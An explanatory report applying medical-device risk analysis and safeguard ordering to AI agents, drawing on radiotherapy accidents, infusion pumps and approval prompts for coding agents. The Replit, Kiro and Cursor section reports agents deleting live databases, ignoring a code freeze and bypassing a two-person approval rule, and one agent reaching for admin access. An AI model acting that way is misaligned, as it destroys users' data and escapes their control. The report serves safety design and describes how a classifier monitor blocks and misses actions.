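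Wang and colleagues make the larger claim that the deployment configuration, and not only the model, determines what people can see, stop and undo when an agent fails. This is very plausible. Operator would not have bought any eggs if its settings had only allowed it to report prices. But each incident happened in one configuration, so the collection can't show what the same model would have done in another. The high-autonomy incidents also come mostly from later years, when the models were different. Wang and colleagues propose the right experiment, keeping the model and task fixed while varying the configuration, but they haven't run it.

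The counts can't be used as failure rates, because nobody knows how many times people used these agents without trouble. The counts also come from public reports, which overrepresent severe outcomes, consumer products and incidents covered by English-language journalists, and rarely include failures that a company caught internally. The search also missed some incidents in the two collections. When the researchers checked 280 of the records they had passed over, 23 belonged in the study, which suggests that the search missed roughly 230 in all. None of the 23 needed a new category, so the list of modes is more reliable than the counts.

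### Shielding blocks in Panama, 2000 to 2001

The Instituto Oncológico Nacional in Panama treated cancer with a beam of gamma rays from a cobalt source. Staff placed shielding blocks in the beam to protect healthy tissue. A physicist traced the outline of each block on a tablet connected to a computer, and planning software calculated how long the beam should stay on. In May 2001, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sent a team of experts to find out why patients had received far too much radiation. The IAEA's *Investigation of an Accidental Exposure of Radiotherapy Patients in Panama* (2001) describes what the team found.

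The software accepted at most four blocks per beam direction when it produced a map of the dose. One of the doctors wanted maps for treatments with five. At first the physicists left the smallest block out of the calculation. They knew this made the dose a few per cent too low but accepted it as a temporary solution.

In August 2000 they found what looked like a better way. They traced all the blocks as a single shape, following the inner edges in one loop and then the outer edges in a second, like the two edges of a picture frame. The software accepted the outline. The method was also quicker, so they began using it for treatments with four blocks too.

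The calculated treatment time was about twice what it should have been when both loops ran in the same direction, but essentially correct when they ran in opposite directions. Nobody had written the new method down, so some patients got one version and some the other.

The software had no check for an outline that looped twice, so it accepted the shape. No warning appeared, and the diagram on the printout was the same as for blocks entered correctly. The manual gave the limit of four blocks but no instructions for tracing them. A separate section on the calculations said that clockwise and anticlockwise outlines gave the same result, but this did not help users who were drawing two loops at once.

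The IAEA team reproduced the error. When the team entered the four blocks separately, the dose map was nearly the same as for an open beam. When they entered the same blocks as a double loop, the software calculated only about half the correct dose at a depth of 10 cm, so it doubled the treatment time to compensate. The team then traced a double loop around one small block in a corner, where it should hardly have mattered, and got the same error, which showed that the error did not depend on the number of blocks. Consultants from an American hospital suspected that the software mishandled scattered radiation, but they had no full explanation.

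Staff used the longer times for 28 patients. Eight had died by the time the team visited, at least five of them probably from radiation. One death was most likely due to cancer, and the team couldn't determine the cause of the other two. The team found radiation injuries in 18 of the 20 survivors and expected about three-quarters of the survivors to develop serious complications, some perhaps fatal.

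### The missing check in Panama

The cobalt machine in Panama worked properly, unlike the Therac-25, a 1980s radiotherapy machine whose software faults caused overdoses. Staff checked the cobalt machine daily, and two physicists checked that the numbers on each patient's chart matched the computer's output. But nobody checked whether the output was right, so a wrong number passed the check if it had been copied correctly.

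The missing check was a short calculation by hand. The dose from one beam direction is

dose = time × dose rate × field factor × depth factor × tray factor

The field factor corrects for the size of the beam, the depth factor is the share of the maximum dose that reaches the tumour, and the tray factor allows for the tray that holds the blocks. For the front beam of the first patient in the IAEA's list, this gives

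1.51 min × 1.77 Gy/min × 1.06 × 0.59 × 0.982 = 1.64 Gy

where Gy stands for gray, the unit of radiation dose. The other three directions added 1.67, 0.63 and 0.77 Gy, for a total of 4.71 Gy per session. A normal session delivers about 2 Gy. Anyone with a pocket calculator could have found the error before the first patient lay down.

Staff had other chances to notice the problem. The front and back beams typically ran for more than a minute for the affected patients, compared with about 0.6 minutes for similar patients. But the hospital treated 70 to 80 people a day, many in the evening with only a technologist present. In November 2000 doctors saw unusually long-lasting diarrhoea in some patients and asked the physicists to review the treatment plans. The physicists found nothing wrong because they did not check the computer's calculations. They identified the problem in March 2001.

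Outside experts had audited the department in February, while the overdoses were going on. They tested the software as designed, with a single block, and got an accurate dose. Nobody told them that staff had changed the way they entered several blocks, and no written procedure described the change, so the audit did not test the method staff were using to treat patients.

### Classifying the Panama error

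| Scheme | Class | Why |
|---|---|---|
| IEC | Use error | The software could have refused the outline, so the maker still had a reasonable means of control and the act was not abnormal use |
| Reason | Knowledge-based mistake | The physicists did what they intended, but misunderstood how the software would treat the shape |
| Stage of the act | Cognition | They read the screen correctly and traced the shape as planned |
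| Parasuraman and Riley | Misuse, and arguably abuse | Staff trusted the calculated times, and the hospital had no quality control for the software that produced them |
| Wang and colleagues | Failure goes undetected; no effective repair | The wrong times reached patients unnoticed, and nobody can take radiation back |

The last row fits only loosely, because planning software is not an agent. Someone might also object to the first row, since the physicists knew they were working around a limit. But they were trying to get a more accurate dose than before, and nothing in the manual indicated that their method was wrong. If a maker could call every workaround abnormal use, it would never have to find out why people needed one.

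The remedy depends on how the error is classified. Calling it a mistake, or a failure of cognition, suggests a clearer manual and an explanation of how the software reads an outline, which would probably have prevented this error. Calling it misuse suggests checking the output independently, which would have caught this error and any others nobody had thought of. The IAEA recommended both, along with an on-screen warning, but a hospital could have introduced only the independent check by itself the next day.

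### The use-related risk analysis

Device makers record possible errors in a table called a use-related risk analysis. FDA staff went through its columns at their town hall in July 2026. The table below explains them, with the Panama case as an example of what a maker might have written:

| Column | What the maker writes | Panama |
|---|---|---|
| Task ID | A label for the task | 2A |
| User task | One specific task | Trace the shielding blocks |
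| Possible use error | What the user could do wrong or leave out | Traces several blocks as one shape |
| Hazardous situation | The circumstances that expose someone to a hazard | The beam stays on for twice the correct time |
| Potential harm | The specific injury | Destroyed bowel lining, infection of the blood, death |
| Severity of harm | A level on a scale that the maker defines | Highest |
| Critical task | Yes or no | Yes |
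| Risk control measures | Design features such as interlocks, other choices in the interface, or labels and instructions | The software refuses an outline that loops twice |
| Validation method | How the maker will show that the measure works | Physicists plan a five-block treatment in a simulation |

The FDA defines a critical task as one that would or could cause serious harm to the patient or user if done incorrectly or not at all. The IEC added the term to its own standard in the 2020 amendment, according to Emergo by UL (2020). Critical tasks get the most attention in later testing, so it matters a great deal whether a task is marked as critical.

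The table is limited to errors that someone has imagined. The maker of the planning software might never have thought of a double loop, but it could easily have written "enters the blocks incorrectly", which leads to the same hazardous situation and the same severity. A safeguard aimed at the result, such as an independent calculation of the treatment time, doesn't depend on predicting exactly how the user will go wrong. So it is often better to describe an error broadly than to leave it out because nobody knows the details. The FDA also expects makers to keep updating the table as they learn more.

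### Why the table has no column for probability

Many risk tables multiply severity by likelihood. Suppose the software's maker had scored both from 1 to 5. A doubled dose would get 5 for severity and, because nobody had heard of it happening, 1 for likelihood, which gives a score of 5. A faint printout that staff have to print again might get 2 for severity and 4 for likelihood, which gives a score of 8, so the maker would have put fixing the printer ahead of preventing the doubled dose.

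The low score for likelihood would only have meant that the error was new to the person filling in the table. Nobody can reliably predict how often people will make a particular use error, as the IEC and the FDA both hold. Multiplying severity by a guessed likelihood makes the result look more precise than it is, and can push the worst outcomes down the list. Ranking by severity alone avoids this, because people can usually say how bad a result would be even if they have no idea how often it will happen.

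One objection to ranking by severity is that it makes too many tasks critical, because an agent whose account can send and delete mail could do serious harm during almost any task. That is a real drawback, but a long critical list also shows the company that the account has too many permissions. Restricting them would take several tasks off the list at once.

Severity should decide which tasks are critical, even though an AI system's own errors are easier to count than a nurse's. A developer can run an agent on the same mailbox a thousand times and measure how often it archives a final demand. These rates are useful for comparing two versions of the agent and can help in choosing between safeguards, but they only hold for the conditions of the test. In the compaction experiment, the agent deleted mail only after the software had shortened its history, so a developer who measured only short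 sessions would have put the likelihood at zero. The rates also don't include the receptionist's errors, which are as hard to predict as anyone's.

Probability still matters in device safety. ISO 14971, the general risk standard, defines risk as a combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. But a maker can wait to estimate the likelihood until there is some evidence for it.

### Four tasks around the mailbox agent

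The company first needs its own severity scale, since physical injury is unlikely. Here 1 is a nuisance, 2 is a loss of some hours of work, 3 is a serious loss from which the company can recover, and 4 is a permanent loss, or harm to someone outside the company. Tasks rated 3 or 4 are critical. The safeguards are first ideas.

| ID | User task | Possible use error | Hazardous situation | Potential harm | Severity | Critical task | Safeguard | How to test it |
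|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Approve the agent's proposals | Clicks "approve all" without reading | A final demand sits unread in the archive | The supplier stops deliveries or sues | 3 | **Yes** | Separate approval before archiving anything from a supplier | A simulated shift with a ringing phone and one final demand in the batch |
| 2 | Stop the agent | Types "stop" into the chat and assumes that it worked | The agent finishes its batch, using an account that can delete and send mail | Mail disappears for good, or private mail reaches a stranger | 4 | **Yes** | A button that cuts off the account at once | Staff try to stop the agent in the middle of a bad batch |
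| 3 | Add a rule to the mail program | Adds one that moves messages before the agent sees them | Nobody reads the messages | The company misses a legal deadline | 3 | **Yes** | An alert to the office manager about every new rule | A receptionist adds a rule to a test mailbox |
| 4 | Correct the agent's labels | Marks a routine message as urgent | Someone reads a dull message too soon | A few wasted minutes | 1 | No | None | None |

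The error in row 4 may well happen every day, while the one in row 2 may never happen, so including guesses about likelihood in the table could have reversed their order.

Row 3 would be easy to miss, because a receptionist who adds a mail rule isn't using the agent. It is in the table because the use specification listed an old rule that moved messages and noted that any receptionist could add another. Row 2 also depends on the specification, because a delayed stop would be much less serious if the agent's account could only read and move mail.

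The company can expand each critical row into a hazard-related use scenario. The scenario for row 1 might start at 4:50 p.m. on the last day of the month. A temp with only the printed sheet has 80 proposals waiting, and the last bus leaves at five. The agent has proposed archiving a final demand with the subject "Account update". The temp clicks "approve all" twice and goes home. The details matter because removing any of them might remove the error.

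The table has a serious flaw when applied to agents, because every row begins with a user's task. If the company gets tired of approvals and lets the agent archive mail by itself, row 1 disappears because no user has a task to do wrong. The table then looks safer, with one fewer critical task, although the final demand is even more likely to be archived unread. The accounts department's invoice agent already has no row, because it archives messages in the same mailbox without asking anyone.

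The company could fix this by giving each action that an agent takes alone its own row. The row would name a possible breakdown instead of a use error, and the 12 failure modes could serve as the list of prompts. For "the agent archives a message", the company would ask whether anyone can see that it happened, stop it in time and undo it afterwards. Archiving is easy to undo, but only for someone who knows that a message is missing. The severity would still be 3 and the row still critical.

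## Choosing safeguards that work where the system is used

The risk table for the mailbox agent lists a suggested safeguard for each critical task: an extra approval, a stop button and an alert to the office manager. Each depends on somebody noticing a problem and acting on it, which is hard to count on at a front desk where the phone keeps ringing. Device makers have a standard order for choosing safeguards that starts with those that require the least from the user.

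### The order in ISO 14971

ISO 14971 ranks safeguards by preference and effectiveness. The FDA gives examples for use errors:

1. Safe design makes the error impossible or less likely. A connector fits only the right socket, or the maker removes a feature that people keep selecting by mistake.
2. Protective measures stop the error or warn of it. They include physical guards, interlocks (mechanisms that block an action until a condition is met), warning screens and low-battery alerts.
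3. Information for safety tells users about the hazard, through warnings in the manual or through training.

The order reflects how much each safeguard relies on the user at the moment of danger. A connector that fits only one socket works for an exhausted nurse who has never opened the manual. A written warning works only if the nurse has read it, remembers it and believes it. The FDA's advice to people with glucose monitors to check their phone settings every month is at the bottom for this reason.

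The lower classes of safeguards are still useful. The FDA expects many safeguards to be only partly effective, so it wants manufacturers to combine them, and to add warnings and training unless a design change removes the error completely.

Some of the FDA's examples fit AI systems poorly. The FDA counts automating an error-prone task as safe design, which makes sense for a calculation that nurses often get wrong but less sense for an AI agent, which makes errors of its own. The FDA's list also puts warning screens in the same class as interlocks, even though a warning screen, like a manual, needs an attentive reader. A more useful question for an agent is whether a safeguard still works when nobody is paying attention.

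### How the Therac-25 lost its interlocks

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) built the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine, and hospitals installed eleven. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machines gave six patients massive overdoses, killing at least three. The standard account is *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993).

The machine treated shallow tumours with an electron beam, which magnets spread over the treatment area. For deeper tumours, it turned the beam into X-rays and passed them through a metal filter. The filter absorbed most of the X-rays, so the electron beam had to be about 100 times stronger. A turntable moved the right equipment into place for each treatment. The danger was that the machine might produce the strong beam while the turntable was in the wrong position.

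An earlier model, the Therac-20, had separate electronic circuits and mechanical interlocks to prevent this. AECL decided not to duplicate all of them in the Therac-25 and relied on software instead. Its 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors. It put the probability of the computer selecting the wrong energy at one in a hundred billion and gave no justification for the number.

In March 1986, an operator in Tyler, Texas, was preparing a man for electron treatment. Most of her patients needed X rays, so she typed "x" out of habit. When she noticed the mistake, she moved the cursor up, changed the "x" to "e" and pressed the return key until she reached the bottom of the screen. She had done the job for some time and worked quickly.

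The software, meanwhile, was setting the machine's bending magnets, which took about eight seconds. It was supposed to check for changes throughout that time, but a programming mistake made it stop checking after the first part of the wait. If an operator finished editing within the eight seconds, the screen showed the new settings and the turntable moved to the electron position, but the beam kept its old settings. In Tyler, the screen also displayed "verified" and "beam ready".

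The operator turned on the beam. The machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54", along with a dose of 6 units instead of the 202 she had requested. The reading was low because the sensors couldn't measure such an intense beam. She pressed "P" for "proceed". The patient had felt something like an electric shock and was getting up to find help when the second dose hit him. The operator couldn't see or hear him because the video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken.

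Simulations later put his dose at 16,500 to 25,000 rads, when his treatment called for 180. He died five months after the accident. AECL's engineers tested the machine for a day and couldn't reproduce the malfunction, so the hospital started using it again. Three weeks after the first accident, the same operator made the same correction for another patient, who also died.

The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, then worked with the operator until they could produce the malfunction themselves. They had to edit quickly, which took Hager some practice. Leveson and Turner report that AECL's engineer could not reproduce it the next day until Hager explained how fast he had to type. Someone still learning the screen might never have edited fast enough to trigger the fault.

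The Therac-20 is an unusually good comparison because its software contained the same fault that killed patients on the Therac-25. At the University of Chicago, students learned on a Therac-20 that blew fuses whenever a new class started, sometimes three times a week. Frank Borger, a physicist there, traced the blown fuses to the creative ways students edited the settings. Separate circuits had kept the beam from turning on, so the fault only blew fuses.

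### Forty malfunctions a day

The operator in Tyler pressed "P" without knowing what Malfunction 54 meant, and couldn't have found out from the manuals. The one that came with the machine didn't explain the malfunction codes, and the maintenance manual only listed them. An AECL technician later testified that this one meant the dose had been either too high or too low.

Malfunctions were also routine. A therapist at another clinic reported that low dose rates alone caused an average of 40 on some days. The operator testified that most malfunctions had nothing to do with patient safety, and that her training had led her to believe an overdose was virtually impossible. Because malfunctions were so frequent and usually harmless, operators learned from experience to press "P".

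After a serious fault, the operator had to reset everything, but after a "treatment pause" the operator could resume by pressing one key, up to five times in a row. In November 1985, Canada's radiation regulator asked AECL to make dose-rate malfunctions end the treatment. AECL instead lowered the limit on retries from five to three. The regulator's rule would not have prevented the first overdose in Tyler, which came before the machine displayed any message, but it might well have prevented the second dose to the same man.

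Much of the danger came from attempts to save operators time. Before AECL installed the first machine, operators complained that entering a treatment took too long, so AECL let them copy the existing values by pressing the return key. Leveson and Turner cite this as a change that made the machine easier to use but less safe. They still call the interface "really a side issue" in the accidents. They are right about the first dose in Tyler, since no wording on the screen could have stopped a beam that had already fired.

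AECL's first remedy was a letter asking hospitals to remove the cap from the cursor-up key and tape over the contacts. Anyone who made a typing error would then have to enter the whole prescription again. This was crude but fairly high in the order of preference, because it didn't depend on anyone's attention. The FDA objected to the letter, which did not describe the defect or explain why the key should be disabled. Without that explanation, a hospital might well put the key back.

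AECL eventually added a hardware circuit that shut off the beam after a single pulse that was too strong, whatever the software was doing. Leveson and Turner conclude that makers should keep standard hardware interlocks when they add computer control. They also argue that operators can't be responsible for checking the software unless they have a way to detect its errors. The operator in Tyler had no way to do this, because everything the operator could check was wrong.

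### Soft and hard limits on infusion pumps

Modern infusion pumps, which deliver drugs into a vein, have both warnings and interlocks. Each hospital loads its pumps with a library of drugs and doses. If a nurse enters a dose beyond a soft limit, the pump displays an alert that the nurse can override, but the nurse can't override a hard limit.

Souza, Mourad and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Drug Library Compliance and Alert Rates in Smart Infusion Pumps*, analysed 13.7 million infusions at 90 institutions between 2014 and 2020. The researchers work for Baxter, which makes infusion pumps. The pumps issued about one alert for every three infusions, and nurses overrode 96.4% of the alerts they could override.

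Many of the 96.4% of alerts that nurses overrode may not have involved a mistake. Most were warnings about a large change in the infusion rate, and nurses often change the rate on purpose as a patient's condition changes. The data don't include the reasons for the overrides. But a nurse who sees so many unnecessary alerts has little reason to read the next one carefully.

The other 3.6% still amounted to about 136,000 alerts after which a nurse changed the settings. Some of those changes may have prevented serious harm, so removing the soft limits would be a mistake. It would be better to adjust them so that normal doses don't trigger alerts.

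Hard limits made up only a small share of alerts but accounted for 68% of those that led to reprogramming. Souza and colleagues counted every hard-limit alert as a success by definition, so this figure doesn't prove that hard limits work better. A nurse who meets a hard limit can also run the infusion without the drug library, which removes the limits. Nurses ran 3.9% of all infusions that way, though not necessarily because of a hard limit.

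The best evidence for hard limits comes from *Smart pumps improve medication safety but increase alert burden in neonatal care*, a study of more than 370,000 infusions in a neonatal intensive care unit. Staff overrode 79% of the alerts for exceeding a soft maximum. The hard limits stopped 160 attempts to exceed them, with doses as high as 7 to 29 times the maximum. There is probably no good reason to give a newborn 29 times the maximum dose, so a limit that staff cannot override is well worth some inconvenience.

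But a dose limit can only catch a wrong dose. *Exploring the Current Landscape of Intravenous Infusion Practices and Errors (ECLIPSE)* describes a survey of one hospital's infusions that found 37 with the wrong rate and 14 with the wrong drug. The survey's researchers estimated that pumps with dose limits would have prevented only one of these errors. A rate can be wrong for a particular patient but still within the normal range, and a normal dose of the wrong drug can also fall within the pump's limits.

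### Approval prompts in AI agents

Coding agents have the same problem as the pumps. Claude Code, an agent from the AI company Anthropic, used to ask for permission before running most commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these prompts. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

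Most of those commands were probably safe, so careful users would also have had a high approval rate. An experiment provides better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for what they believed was a coding study. At some point in each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, though approving it had no effect. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% once they had answered 50 or more prompts.

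The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than people with their own files at risk. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in showing that fewer interruptions would be safe. But low stakes alone can't easily explain the decline over the session, because the stakes were the same at the start.

Users had found ways around the prompts. About a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skipped all permission checks, and nearly half of active command-line users had written rules to let certain commands run without a prompt. A safeguard this annoying can leave people less protected than a milder one, because they turn it off.

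Anthropic responded by having a second model approve actions. It launched this "auto mode" as a preview on 24 March 2026 (*Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026) and made it the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans from 14 August. Reading files and editing inside the project need no approval. For riskier actions, a classifier checks whether the user has authorised them. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent tries to find a safer approach. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, a person has to take over. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar mode called Auto-review.

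The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations. Anthropic removed these so that the agent couldn't persuade the classifier to make a bad decision. This is an advantage over the receptionist, who reads the agent's own description of its proposed action.

In the experiment, the classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. The figures that Anthropic published are enough to work out how often the two checks agreed:

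| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 |

It seems natural to use both checks, since a person might catch what the classifier misses. Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, argues that a person and an AI system with different weaknesses can be much safer together than either is alone. If a person catches 80% of hazards, an AI system catches 70% and their errors are independent, both miss only

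0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06

or 6% of them. These are assumed figures rather than measurements, but the arithmetic is right.

A second check adds very little if it approves almost everything. In Anthropic's experiment, the testers missed 86.4% of the dangerous commands and the classifier missed 11.0%. If their errors had been independent, both would have missed about 9.5% of the commands. Both actually missed 110 out of 1,053, or 10.4%, so their errors were nearly independent, as Radpour recommends. Adding the person still reduced the misses only from 11.0% to 10.4%.

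In an earlier test on 52 real cases where Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, the classifier missed 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. For example, one user had said "clean up the PR", which did not clearly authorise overwriting the project's history. Anthropic advises people to keep reviewing high-stakes changes themselves.

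People can review well when the question is worth their time. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for whole tasks, compared with 3% of its requests to run individual commands. Some of the plan rejections are surely about taste rather than safety, but they show that people read the plans. This suggests that the mailbox agent should ask the receptionist fewer questions that each cover more of the task.

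### Doctors who received wrong advice

The testers in Anthropic's experiment judged commands during a dull session. Doctors making a diagnosis have more training and more reason to think carefully, so they should be better at catching an AI system's mistakes.

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial in Pakistan. All 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers deliberately put errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. Other doctors, who didn't know which group a participant belonged to, scored the answers.

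Doctors given unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and those given altered ones scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 7.3 to 20.7). The doctors knew that such systems make mistakes and were free to ignore the recommendations.

The trial had no group without AI, so part of the difference may come from the AI helping the first group rather than harming the second. It also can't show whether the training helped, because everyone received it. But it does show that 20 hours of training did not make doctors immune to bad advice, which is consistent with ISO 14971 ranking training last.

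Checking worked much better in an earlier study by Reverberi and colleagues (2022), *Experimental evidence of effective human–AI collaboration in medical decision-making*. Twenty-one endoscopists judged growths in 504 videos from real colonoscopies, with and without advice from an AI system. Correct advice influenced them more (an odds ratio of 3.48) than wrong advice did (1.85). An odds ratio of 1 would mean no influence, so wrong advice still made them more likely to choose the wrong answer. But they resisted it often enough that the endoscopists and the AI system together did better than either alone.

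The studies differ in too many ways to say for certain why their results were so different. One likely reason is that the endoscopists were specialists doing a narrow task they did all the time, so they had their own strong opinion to compare with the advice. Another is that a short label for a growth is easier to disagree with than a well-written argument for the wrong diagnosis. If this is right, a human check works best when the person can form a judgement from the original evidence. The receptionist would need to see the supplier's email as well as the agent's summary.

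### What the EU AI Act asks of human oversight

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output, decide not to use the system, and override or reverse what it has done. They must also be able to stop it with a button or something similar. The article also requires that they be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

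Awareness is the weakest part of this list. The doctors in Pakistan had learned to be critical of AI output and still followed wrong advice. The stop button and the power to reverse an action are more promising, because someone can test whether they work. A separate article requires companies that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, but a receptionist who answers the phone every five minutes might have all of these and still lack the time to oversee the system.

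The Act originally applied these duties to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until, at the latest, December 2027 for uses such as screening job applicants and August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. Companies need to check the current text of the Act before relying on either set of dates. The mail sorter is probably not high-risk, so neither set is likely to apply to it.

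### Replit, Kiro and the difference between a rule and a permission

Oversight matters less if the agent cannot do the worst things. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a company founder, was building software with an AI agent from Replit. He had declared a freeze and repeatedly told the agent to make no changes. According to Wang and colleagues, the agent deleted his company's live database anyway, then reported that it had done so without permission.

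The freeze was only an instruction. Nothing in the system prevented the agent from running the command, so the database was safe only as long as the model did as it was told. An agent can fail to follow an instruction for many reasons, including that the software has dropped it from the conversation, as in the compaction experiments. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded by announcing that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones. This is a much better safeguard than a firmer instruction because it works regardless of what the agent has read or remembered.

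The outage at Amazon later that year is a harder case because there was supposed to be a safeguard beyond the agent's instructions. Amazon required two people to approve changes to its live systems. When an engineer gave Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, a bug to fix, it inherited the engineer's elevated permissions, bypassed the two-person rule and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours.

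Amazon later called this user error rather than an AI failure, because the engineer had broader permissions than expected. That may be a fair description of the cause, but it isn't much of a defence. A device engineer would ask why the system let an agent inherit those permissions. A person with broad access usually hesitates before taking down a live service and may never have needed a lock, but an agent with the same access might try it within seconds.

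Time is also why a stop button can't replace a permission. In one incident that Wang and colleagues collected, a coding agent in the program Cursor deleted a live database and its backups in about nine seconds. Except by luck, nobody can read a message, understand it and find the stop button that quickly.

Permissions take work to set up and maintain. Somebody has to decide what access the agent needs, and a new task may fail until somebody grants it more. People are then tempted to grant far too much, and agents can make the same choice. In one case at Anthropic, somebody asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control before the classifier blocked it.

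### Safeguards for the mailbox agent

The company made the same mistake as Amazon when it copied the agent's account from a receptionist's. Correcting this is the obvious place to start, and the company can then choose safeguards for the three critical tasks in its risk table:

| Critical task | Safeguard | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Approve the agent's proposals | The agent can archive only mail from senders on an agreed list. Everything else stays in the inbox with a label. | A fuller inbox, and a list that somebody has to maintain |
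| Stop the agent | The agent gets its own account, which can read and move mail but not delete or send it. A button on the desk computer disables the account. | Staff delete and answer mail themselves. After a stop, they have to sort out a half-finished batch. |
| Add a rule to the mail program | Only the office manager can add rules, after seeing which of last month's messages the new rule would have moved. | Receptionists wait for the manager, who gets more interruptions |

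The first safeguard is a list of senders whose mail is safe to archive. It replaces the separate approval the company had in mind for supplier mail. That approval would have been one more prompt among hundreds, and it would have missed suppliers writing from new addresses because the system wouldn't have recognized them. With the list, mail from an unknown address stays in the inbox, so a gap in the list leaves the inbox less tidy but doesn't cause a final demand to be archived.

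The list also lets the receptionist stop approving most of the archiving. Suppose 150 of the 250 messages on a normal day are newsletters and automatic notices from listed senders. The agent can archive those by itself, and the receptionist deals with the other 100 in the inbox, where the whole message is visible. The mail program has to enforce the list, because the agent could ignore a list that appeared only in its instructions, as happened with the code freeze.

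Some risk remains. A bank might send a fraud warning from the address it normally uses for newsletters, and the agent would archive it. The company could keep archived mail for a year and have somebody look through a sample every Friday, which would take perhaps ten minutes a week. A final demand could also sit in the inbox labelled "routine" until it was too late, so people shouldn't rely only on the labels to decide what to read first.

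For the second task, the limited account is a stronger safeguard than the button, because the worst the agent can then do is put messages in the wrong folders, and a log of its moves would make that easy to undo. The drawback is that the agent can't send mail, which will matter when somebody suggests that it also answer simple questions by email. The company would then have to decide whether that is worth the risk of private mail reaching a stranger, instead of discovering that the agent could already send mail.

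The third safeguard is a preview, which replaces an alert to the office manager about each new rule. The preview shows the manager the problem before the rule starts moving mail, whereas an alert would have arrived afterwards. The preview would also have exposed the old rule about "statement" in the subject line if anyone had run it on a month that included a final demand. An alert would probably have worked reasonably well too, because new rules are rare and the manager wouldn't have learned to ignore alerts about them.

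The FDA wants device makers to test every safeguard, partly to find out whether it creates a new hazard. Here, the most likely new hazard is the fuller inbox. At the end of the month, when 600 messages arrive each day, a receptionist might start selecting whole pages of mail and archiving them by hand, which would have much the same effect as the old "approve all" button.

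## Testing early with small groups of users

The company has chosen safeguards for the mailbox agent, but the receptionists haven't used any of them yet. Formative evaluation is a cheap way to find out whether the safeguards work. Testers watch a few people use an unfinished design, change whatever caused trouble, and test again.

### Choosing a method

Testing can start as soon as there is something to look at. The FDA accepts simple mock-ups and notes that design flaws are easier and cheaper to fix at this stage than after the final test exposes them. The IEC advises makers to run several formative evaluations and recommends heuristic analysis, cognitive walk-throughs and usability tests.

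In a heuristic analysis, specialists compare the interface with established design principles, without involving users. One such principle is that a system should always show what it is doing. A reviewer using that principle would soon ask how anyone can tell that the mailbox agent has stopped. In an expert review, the specialists rely more on their own experience. Both methods are quick, but they depend on specialists predicting what people will do.

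In a cognitive walk-through, a facilitator guides a participant through a task and asks what they are thinking at each step. Paper drawings of the interface can be enough. The method is good for discovering that a receptionist misunderstands a label, but poor for discovering what they forget when the phone rings, because the facilitator's questions keep their attention on the task.

In simulated use, a kind of usability test, participants work more independently on realistic tasks, with a dummy patient or a copy of a real mailbox. Testers can add noise, interruptions and rare emergencies.

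The FDA does not set a number of participants for a formative round. The right number depends on how complicated the device is, how much its users vary and what the maker still needs to learn. Makers often choose five, which is enough to reveal many common problems but will miss some rare ones. Three rounds of five are usually more useful than one round of 15, because later participants can test the fixes made after earlier rounds.

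### What to record and when to stop

The observer writes down every use error, close call and hesitation, then asks the participant to explain what happened. The explanation helps distinguish errors of perception from errors of understanding, which can look the same from outside. For an AI agent, testers also need a log of the inputs the model received and the commands it sent, because an agent can act faster than the observer can take notes.

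A formative evaluation has no pass mark because its purpose is to find problems. A round that finds six serious problems may be more useful than one that finds none. The results also apply to a design that is about to change, and five people are too few for a reliable error rate. A pass mark would give testers a reason to make the test easy, and the FDA warns that testing with unusually careful or well-trained participants can hide problems.

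The FDA wants makers to keep changing and testing the design until it is ready for the final test, but gives no formula for deciding when it is ready. A reasonable rule is to stop once participants have tried every critical task under the worst conditions in the use specification and a round with new participants reveals no new serious problems. If a maker skips this early testing and finds flaws in the final test, the FDA considers that test only a formative evaluation.

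### One round for the mailbox agent

Suppose the company invites both receptionists, two agency temps and the office manager to try the agent, one at a time. The temps get only the printed sheet, as they would in real life. The results below are invented.

Each participant works with a copy of the mailbox that receives a full month-end load of 600 messages. A small mailbox would be easier to prepare but could miss failures, since Summer Yue's agent behaved well in a small one. The agent starts with a nearly full saved history, so that the software summarises it during the session.

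The participant has to clear the inbox by five o'clock. One of the emails is a final demand with the subject "Account update". After ten minutes, the facilitator phones, pretending to be a customer with a long question. Later the facilitator sends the participant to the stockroom with a phone, then texts that a customer's emails are disappearing. They really are disappearing, because the facilitator has put that customer on the list of safe senders.

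| What happened | Participants | Their explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Archived a page of "routine" mail, including the final demand | 1 | Thought "routine" meant that the agent had dealt with it |
| Selected the same page, then noticed the demand and cancelled | 1 | Was hurrying after the phone call |
| Typed "stop" into the chat from the phone and believed that the agent had stopped | 3 | The chat had marked the message as delivered |
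| Hesitated, then ran back to press the button on the desk computer | 2 | Weren't sure that the chat would work |

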